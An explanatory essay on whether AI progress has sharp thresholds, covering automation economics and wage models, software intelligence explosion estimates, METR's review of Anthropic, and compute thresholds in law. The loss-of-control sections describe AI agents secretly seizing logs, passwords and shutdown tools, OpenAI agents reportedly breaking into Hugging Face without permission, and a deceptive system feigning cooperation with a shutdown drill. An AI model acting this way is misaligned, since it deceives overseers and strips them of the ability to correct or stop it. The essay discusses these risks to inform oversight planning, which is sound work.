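In year 1, a firm that tried AI on this task would conclude that it was useless. Three years later, AI would succeed more than half the time, although it had improved at the same rate throughout. The calculation may also help explain why METR's task horizon grows exponentially. An AI that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving its error rate roughly doubles that number.

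A single error usually does less damage in real work, because people and machines can notice and correct it. But better checking can also make the success rate jump. If a second program corrects nine out of ten errors, reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step, and success on the 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 per cent with no improvement in the underlying model.

Across a whole economy, these jumps would happen at different times. With a 4 per cent error rate per step, AI completes a five-step task about 82 per cent of the time but almost never finishes one with 100 steps. A labour ministry would see short clerical tasks automated first and long projects much later, unless many occupations depended on tasks of similar length.

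### The slowest part of the work

AI may also do part of a job perfectly and leave the rest to people. Suppose a company takes ten days to close its monthly accounts, and each stage has to wait for the one before. If AI does half of this work instantly, the company finishes in five days, twice as fast as before. If AI does 90 per cent, the work takes one day, ten times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, it takes a tenth of a day, 100 times as fast.

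In general, if a share s of sequential work becomes instantaneous, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Steady growth in s therefore has little effect at first and a much larger effect as s approaches 100 per cent. Raising s from 50 to 51 per cent speeds up the work by about 2 per cent, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the speed.

In practice, AI takes time to do its share of the work, which weakens the effect. If it does 90 per cent of the work ten times as fast as people, the whole process is only about five times as fast. A rule can also prevent the final surge. If the law requires an auditor to spend a day checking a company's accounts, the process will take at least a day however good AI becomes.

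AI Impacts considered a related argument for sudden change. An AI has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace someone, and by then it may be far better than people at most parts. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for every road might also be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars became common. AI Impacts replied that new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them, so some of the benefit arrives early, although combining people and machines may be inefficient.

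### When AI becomes cheaper than labour

Steady progress can lead a single firm to change abruptly once AI becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose a clerk processes a batch of invoices for £30, while AI costs £120 for the same batch but halves in price every year. The firm keeps its clerk for two years, until the prices are equal, and then has a reason to replace him because AI is cheaper.

If clerks cost £30 everywhere and AI worked equally well for every firm, the whole industry would switch at about the same time. But firms have different break-even prices. *AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the differences to labour costs, the quality of AI's output, regulation, what customers prefer and how routine the work is. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds the costs of checking AI's work, accepting liability for it and connecting it to existing systems.

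The spread of break-even prices determines how long the industry takes to switch. If the price halves every year, the number of years between the first switch and the last is log₂(highest break-even price / lowest break-even price). Switching takes four years if break-even prices range from £5 to £80, but only about three and a half months if they range from £27 to £33.

Firms can also replace part of a job, which makes the change more gradual still. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a simple two-way sorting task in which a small AI system replaces about 80 per cent of the labour and a medium-sized one replaces 91 per cent. But a recession might push many firms to cut costs at the same time, and a new law letting AI approve invoices could allow them all to switch on the same day.

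Replacing workers with machines may affect jobs sooner than output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that a firm that switches exactly when a machine and a worker cost the same gains nothing at that moment. It gains later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would. The worker, though, may lose his job on the first day, so an entire occupation could lose its work before economists saw any rise in productivity.

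### How wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages across an economy change as machines take over tasks. They divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading an expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do all the tasks below a certain level of complexity, and do them as well as people. That level rises exponentially, much as computing power has.

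Wages in the model depend on how scarce labour is compared with capital, which includes computers, robots and factories. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work on an automated task. While labour is scarce, firms spread their capital over the automated tasks, with K/Φ for each, and put all their workers on the others, with L/(1 − Φ) for each. As machines become able to do more tasks, capital is spread more thinly and workers crowd into fewer tasks. The two amounts become equal when

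Φ = K / (K + L)

Past this point, labour is no longer scarce. Some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital.

Korinek and Suh give an example with ten times as much capital as labour, where labour stops being scarce once machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then decline, falling by about 85 per cent as the share of tasks rises from 83 to 91 per cent. By the same formulas, total output grows by more than a quarter over that range.

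That example holds capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, so people build more machines, labour becomes scarcer again and wages rise. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. They first suppose that some tasks will always be too complex for machines, which each year take over a constant fraction of those still left to people. With their parameter values, capital grows by 18 per cent a year in the long run once machines do nearly everything, and the result depends on how that compares with the pace of automation:

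- If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages eventually grow by 2 per cent a year.
- At 9 per cent, wages grow by 18 per cent a year, the fastest possible.
- At 15 per cent, wage growth falls to 6 per cent a year, because investment can't keep up.
- Above 18 per cent, wages collapse and stay flat.

These growth rates are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that faster automation can benefit workers up to a point, beyond which it can be disastrous for them.

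If there is instead a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it, and wages then collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh suggest that such a limit may exist because the human brain has finite computing power.

The four simulated scenarios each start with machines doing 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving 66 per cent of income. The 20-year and 5-year timelines come from the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023.

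| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise roughly in line |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
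| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse early and recover from about year 9 |

With these parameters, a collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their starting level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a shorter account of the scenarios, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between them. The bout of automation might be the hardest scenario for a ministry to plan for, because officials would have to support people through several years of very low wages while helping them keep the skills they would need afterwards.

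The model leaves out most of what slows diffusion. In it, firms use machines as soon as they can do a task, without having to reorganise or find someone to accept liability. The model also has one representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so its income can rise even as its wages collapse. Most real households own little capital and would be much worse off.

Korinek and Suh also test two changes that affect wages in opposite directions. If people reserve enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But if a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, accounts for 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. This happens even in the business-as-usual scenario, because the fixed resource holds back investment.

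### The weak links

Other economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to keep growth slow for a long time. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made an influential version of this argument in 2017. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they concluded that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and set off explosive growth, but that the parts of the economy that are hardest to improve would hold growth back. In their model, explosive growth is still possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

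Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back production weak links. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For two tasks producing amounts a and b, with σ equal to 0.5, output Y is given by

1/Y = 1/a + 1/b

If *a* and *b* are both 1, output is ½. If AI makes *a* infinite, output rises only to 1, because *b* still limits it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example from computing. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

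Jones and Tonetti first applied their model to the past. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines and workers had still improved at their actual rates, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines, rather than from using better machines for the same tasks.

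They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes and the model produces infinite income around 2060. Even then, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links.

These dates deserve little confidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a method they call heroic. They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier draft, in which output was about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100.

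Critics mostly object to the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Charles Jones's fastest case. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

Investors may also have a reason to target bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI that improves at a task as it gathers data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into those with little data, because those hold back the rest, and automation keeps spreading. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

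### Will the hardest tasks run out?

Both results are possible when tasks complement each other. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5 in their scenarios, and Jones and Tonetti also assume a value well below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which supports the view that machines and people complement each other but is consistent with either result.

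The outcome depends on what a model assumes about the hardest tasks left to people. If machines never take over some of these tasks, and take over the rest slowly enough for investment to keep pace, labor remains scarce and wages grow. If machines eventually do them all, wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario.

The evidence about those tasks is weak. The argument from the human brain suggests that their complexity has some limit, but it doesn't show how close machines are to that limit. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year through 150 years of automation. This fits a long tail of difficult tasks, but it would also fit a tail that ends in 2045. Rising wages wouldn't show that a fall is far off either, since in Korinek and Suh's example wages rise until shortly before they fall.

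Even excellent data might not settle the question in time. Consider two hypothetical economies that follow Korinek and Suh's formulas, each starting with 39 per cent of tasks left to people. In the first, machines take over the same number of tasks each year until none remain after 20 years. In the second, they take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain.

| Year | Tasks left in the first economy | Tasks left in the second economy |
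|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% |
| 5 | 29% | 31% |
| 10 | 20% | 24% |
| 20 | 0% | 14% |

After five years the economies differ by at most two percentage points, too little for a survey of something as vague as "tasks" to detect reliably. Yet wages collapse in the first economy, while in the second they eventually grow by 10 per cent a year. An average such as the Epoch Capabilities Index wouldn't help much, because it doesn't isolate the hardest tasks. A ministry would learn more from regular tests of the tasks that still require a bookkeeper, such as getting an explanation from a client whose receipts don't add up.

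Weak links might also allow AI to do sudden damage long before it can do every job, since it would need to be good at only one thing. Jones points out that when every task is essential, breaking one can be very costly, and that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system.

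## Are automated AI research and loss of control real thresholds?

Some people who don't care whether any system counts as AGI still worry about two possible thresholds: one past which AI would improve itself faster and faster, and one past which people could no longer control it. Toner would discuss four milestones instead of AGI, each of which could bring a different change.

Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. It would begin inside a company, so outsiders would learn of it only if the company told them or allowed an outside inspection.

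AI as adaptable as people could make job losses permanent. When machines took over a task in the past, people usually moved to work that machines couldn't do. AI that learned unfamiliar work as readily as people do could take over that work too. A labour ministry could test an AI system's adaptability by giving it and a new recruit the same unfamiliar job and the same month of training.

If an AI had moral status, for instance because it was conscious, people should treat it differently, even if it could do nothing new. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so people could miss this milestone or believe it had been reached when it hadn't.

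One milestone is self-sufficient AI, which Ajeya Cotra defines in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, etch chips and eventually invent new technology as materials ran short. At the start of 2026, she thought such a set of systems might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

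Nobody can run Cotra's test, but inspectors could go through the supply chain and list the jobs that people still do. Even then, she expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere, and it isn't clear how hard the last few humans would be to replace. Her milestone also depends on deployment. If people still build the power stations, the AIs are not self-sufficient, even if robots could build them. Cotra doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers are eager to automate their own work. A gap that short seems plausible for chip design, but less so for mines and power grids, where equipment lasts for decades and regulators constrain changes.

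### When AI research feeds itself

Automated AI research is the threshold with the most developed theory. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

At first, progress would speed up because there would be more researchers. A company with enough computing power to train a leading model can then use that power to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, and Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach millions within a few years. They guessed that the time AI software takes to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two.

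Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly improvements became harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month, and whose efficiency doubles after two papers. The same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress is accelerating.

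The general version uses one number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever put into it. If S is software quality and E is cumulative effort, then

S ∝ E^r

To double S, the researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But AI is doing the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much work per day. Each doubling therefore takes

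2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.25 this is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. At r = 0.8 it is 1.19, so each takes about 19 per cent more. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the later ones go as follows:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 36 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| 3rd | 42 days | 30 days | 23 days |
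| 5th | 60 days | 30 days | 17 days |
| 10th | 143 days | 30 days | 9 days |
| **First ten together** | **738 days** | **300 days** | **174 days** |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. The formula for r = 1.25 gives infinitely good software after 232 days, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the limits of what it can do on fixed hardware, though they see no reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first AI able to automate the research. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the initial speed-up and the distance to those limits in more detail.

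The threshold at r = 1 is real in the mathematics, but a government would need much the same preparations whether r were just below it or just above it. At r = 0.95 the first ten doublings take 355 days, and at r = 1.05 they take 260. Software improves a thousandfold within a year in both cases, although only the second is an intelligence explosion by this definition.

The table also assumes that ten AIs working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months. In practice researchers duplicate one another's work. Eth and Davidson say that allowing for this would bring both the accelerating and the slowing cases closer to steady exponential growth.

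### How large r might be

Because r compares past progress with past effort, researchers can estimate it before AI automates anything. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI. Of the fields Epoch studied, image recognition is the closest to modern AI, and Epoch's central estimate for it was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch put r at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of resources), 1.6 for how efficiently AI learns from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson made a rougher estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general by comparing improvements of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers.

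They then adjust r upwards, because these studies leave out improvements made after a model's main training and mostly measure reductions in the computation needed rather than new abilities. Each omission might double r. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

The evidence is weaker than that guess suggests. The range for image recognition includes values above and below 1, and the adjustments that raise the estimate clearly above 1 are largely judgement. Epoch AI measured research effort in image recognition by counting paper authors, who may not all contribute equally. Computing power also grew during those years, which let researchers run more experiments. With fixed hardware, AI researchers might have many ideas but too little computing power to test them. Eth and Davidson treat this as a major obstacle, along with the months it can take to train each new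 model, but think that more efficient experiments and training could overcome both.

### What the companies report

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the same feedback in today's partly automated research. They ask when AI progress would speed up without more people or chips. The answer depends on the product of three effects: how much research improves algorithms, how much those improvements raise AI's capability, and how much the added capability contributes to research. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself.

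The first response plays the same role as r. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research resources had both been roughly tripling each year. For the second, they estimate that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third would then have to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

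Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as productively with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

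The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If the true gain were 1.5-fold, the same calculation would give less than 3 per cent per point, about a sixth of what is needed. That would be close to the view of the futurist Ramez Naam, who estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But an average over 16 points hides any recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each new point has been adding more to research than the last.

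Companies' staff surveys can't settle whether automated AI research is a real threshold. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, but the same people thought AI had made them three times as fast. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) learned little about the overall risk from a survey of Anthropic's staff, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research might accelerate before full automation.

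Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's share of the work itself. It said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

The same month, OpenAI claimed that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim, too, rests on the company's own measurements. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help may still save a great deal of time, but it isn't close to running a laboratory.

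### METR's look inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside assessment so far, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

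METR's estimate is newer than Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling, but it doesn't flatly contradict that finding, since its interval extends well below 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own documents had given estimates of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 in the preceding weeks. The rise to 1.9 came at least partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released, so it doesn't show that research sped up in those weeks.

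Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several reasons for caution. METR's broader estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. The index it used consists of easily checked tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Staff told METR that AI helped them mainly as an assistant, although there were signs it would soon contribute more on its own. In informal polls, they put their productivity gain at up to 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

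According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam saw no sign yet in September that AI progress was accelerating. That argument has held up poorly. His main claim, about the strength of the feedback, is harder to check against METR's results, because a company can double its pace by adding people and chips or finding a better method, without any self-sustaining loop. Epoch AI found in April that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR's baseline already includes the first year of those models, so they are a less likely explanation for what happened afterwards.

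A second difficulty is that the loop could become self-sustaining before anyone noticed a change in pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this and finds that it depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how fast research gets harder, so it need not happen at any particular level of capability. In a model with several companies, the loop can become self-sustaining across the industry even if it does not within any single company, because the companies build on one another's improvements. A regulator who studied each company separately could miss this.

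Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI self-improvement can accelerate without limit. Their reasons, given in AI as Normal Technology, include the cost of computing power, the need to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd into popular ideas. They still want early warning of self-improvement in case they are wrong, and concede that it might then have some abrupt effects even if AI spread slowly through the economy. They add that a definition of AGI won't provide this warning, since either AGI or self-improvement could come well before the other.

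A useful warning system would need data that companies mostly keep to themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different kinds of computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic has a reason to refuse. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions in METR's report by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Reporting the data confidentially to a regulator might reduce the risk of speeding up others, but the public still couldn't check the figures.

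### Faster research, narrower gains

Even a true intelligence explosion might leave large parts of the economy untouched for a while. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful for most other work. AI most easily learns tasks where it can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and AI research contains many of these. Bookkeeping includes many tasks that are harder to check, such as deciding whether a client's explanation is credible.

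Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in every field. Fully automated research and AI as adaptable as people may therefore be years apart, and the labour ministry would be wrong to treat the first as a sign that the second was imminent.

Progress in AI research might also come in spurts. If part of the software that runs a model on its chips already works at 50 per cent efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Once AI has used up the easy gains in one part of the process, the parts it can't improve hold back the rest, as bottlenecks do in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues' condition can therefore hold for a year and then fail. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic. According to Noahpinion, he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple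 sums to solving famous problems within a few years, because both reward persistence with neglected but solvable problems.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo proposed a different threshold in a 2020 essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that people trying to prevent a catastrophe should plan around the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That point could come well before an AI visibly seized power, and before any warning from economic growth or a famous milestone.

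Suppose a company puts AI agents in charge of its computer security in March, and the agents are secretly working towards goals of their own. If by April they control the logs, the passwords and the tools that staff would use to shut them down, that is when the company loses control, even if the agents do nothing alarming until December. Historians might be able to identify the date afterwards, but staff would notice nothing unusual at the time.

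Cotra's milestone of AI self-sufficiency does not mark the point where people lose control either. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and keep running. But Planned Obsolescence says they might take control earlier and keep it while people still did the physical work, perhaps under threat or without knowing who they were working for. Cotra therefore wants safeguards in place long before AI is clearly self-sufficient. An AI that tried to take over sooner would have to take steps towards depending less on people, and those steps may be a useful warning sign.

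Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point beyond which people cannot stay in control of AI. They argue that people who believe in one confuse capability with power. They define capability as how well a system solves the tasks it is given, and power as its ability to change its surroundings. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also take power, because people must first give the AI accounts, money and authority. An AI capable of running a ministry's payments office cannot pay anyone if officials only let it read the files. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to supervise AI because mistakes are expensive, and they want regulation where that incentive is too weak.

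The distinction is useful because it identifies something institutions can decide. But the two aren't always separate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they used their capabilities to gain access nobody had given them. OpenAI could act against them once it knew what they were doing, so the incident isn't evidence of a point of no return, but it does show that a sufficiently good hacker can gain some power without permission. How far an AI could go this way depends on the security around it, which people can improve, and on its skill compared with theirs, which they may find harder to limit.

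People disagree about how close such a point might be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after METR's report, Zvi considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass it during 2027. He reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants development paused. Zvi sensibly concludes from this uncertainty that a plan fails if it needs more time than that, or if it works only when the crucial events happen in 2027.

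Planners who can't predict when the point of no return will come can still check periodically that it hasn't passed. The payments office could switch its AI off for a day every few months, replace its passwords without the AI's help, and see whether staff could do the work. A failed drill would be a clear reason to reduce the AI's role. A successful drill would be better evidence against ordinary dependence than against loss of control to a deceptive system, which might cooperate with a drill it recognised.

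### Losing control without an event

People might also hand over power themselves, one reasonable decision at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence this way, even without a sudden jump in capability or an AI plotting against its developers.

According to this argument, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does more of that work, governments and firms have less need to keep people content. For example, a state that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens' education than one that relied on income tax.

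The systems can also weaken one another. Wealth that no longer depends on workers can buy political influence, which can lead to laws that favour further automation. An employer who replaces a clerk with AI, or a department that lets AI draft its rules, may save money and get better work. Those who hold back risk losing to those who don't, so even people who dislike the overall direction may keep automating.

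This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence, even if one accepts their distinction. They are right that people decide how much power to give AI. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that competition will lead people to give away too much of it, and that people will have less reason to supervise AI once supervised systems cost more and perform worse than unsupervised ones. How serious this is depends on whether voters can still change the rules while governments need voters.

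*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that such a process could contain a hidden threshold. Institutions that devote all their effort to visible crises lose the experts who could challenge an AI's decisions, and below some level of expertise, rebuilding it becomes impractical. In Sahoo's simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions. These figures deserve little weight because they come from a single-author workshop paper and rest on assumed equations, not institutional records. The mechanism is more credible, because people do lose skills they no longer use.

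A ministry that let AI decide claims for unemployment benefit could have its staff decide a random tenth of them unaided and compare the results. This would look wasteful in any single year's budget, but the ministry would keep people who knew how to do the work and would find out if they were beginning to lose the skill.

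## Why do laws and governments respond to AI in steps?

A company either has a legal duty to report an incident or it doesn't, and if the question reaches a court, a judge has to decide which. This is one reason laws change in steps even when the danger they address grows smoothly. A driver doing 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one doing 29, but only the first is breaking a 30-mile-an-hour limit.

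Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that a legal definition should cover the cases that need regulation and few others. It should also be precise, understandable to non-experts and easy to apply, and it should still work as technology advances. Precision matters most to the courts. EU law entitles people to know exactly what their obligations are, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute denies people due process if it is so vague that they have to guess at its meaning.

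Schuett finds that even "artificial intelligence" fails this test, because the usual definitions are vague and cover harmless game-playing programs. "AGI" would do worse, since experts can't agree on whether it already exists. Schuett would rather legislators name the techniques, uses and capabilities that create a particular risk.

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most advanced models according to their "systemic risk". Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk works more as a stand-in for how little anyone knows about these models than as a concrete threshold. Legislators made the idea usable by tying it to a number, the amount of computation used to train a model.

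### Why political attention comes in bursts

Governments also respond in steps because they can attend to only a few problems at once. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones based their theory of punctuated equilibrium on this limit in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Most of the time, a small group of officials, firms and legislators runs each area of policy. They broadly agree, and little changes. Then critics persuade people to see the issue differently, and they take it to other institutions, such as the courts or state governments. Attention surges, and policy may change more in two years than in the previous twenty.

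The theory predicts many tiny changes and a few huge ones, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would give. Jones and Baumgartner later found this pattern in US federal budgets. The theory doesn't predict when the next huge change will come.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) makes the more specific prediction that a "focusing event" should push its subject up the political agenda. Focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time. Whether policy then changes depends largely on whether an organised group has a proposal ready. A community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress to prepare better for earthquakes, but there was no comparable community for hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended about 14 years of deadlock over oil pollution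 law, and Congress passed a bill the following year.

The two theories can disagree about what caused a change. Baumgartner and Jones showed that critics of nuclear power in the United States had ended the industry's control over policy well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and utilities had placed their last orders for new reactors by 1978. Yet people often blame the accident, which seems a perfect focusing event, for the end of reactor building in the country.

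### The lines now in law

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria include how many businesses and people use the model.

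A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to a recital that Hannes Snellman reproduces. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding access to models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). An amendment in July postponed many of the Act's other rules but not these (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

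American rules mostly put the line at 10²⁶ FLOP, and several add a test of revenue.

| Rule | What it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
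| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP from developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
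| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developers training models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with duties tiered by size | Manage risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits | A House bill, under revision in November 2026 |

Illinois has gone further than the other states by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A Utah bill with the same two tests as California's failed in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the Trump administration attacked it.

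The training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations has outlasted the executive order that introduced it into American policy. Copying it saved legislators from debating a new number and gave companies a single one to watch. But when President Biden signed the order in October 2023, no known model had reached the threshold. It was chosen to catch the next generation of models, and bills written three years later still use it.

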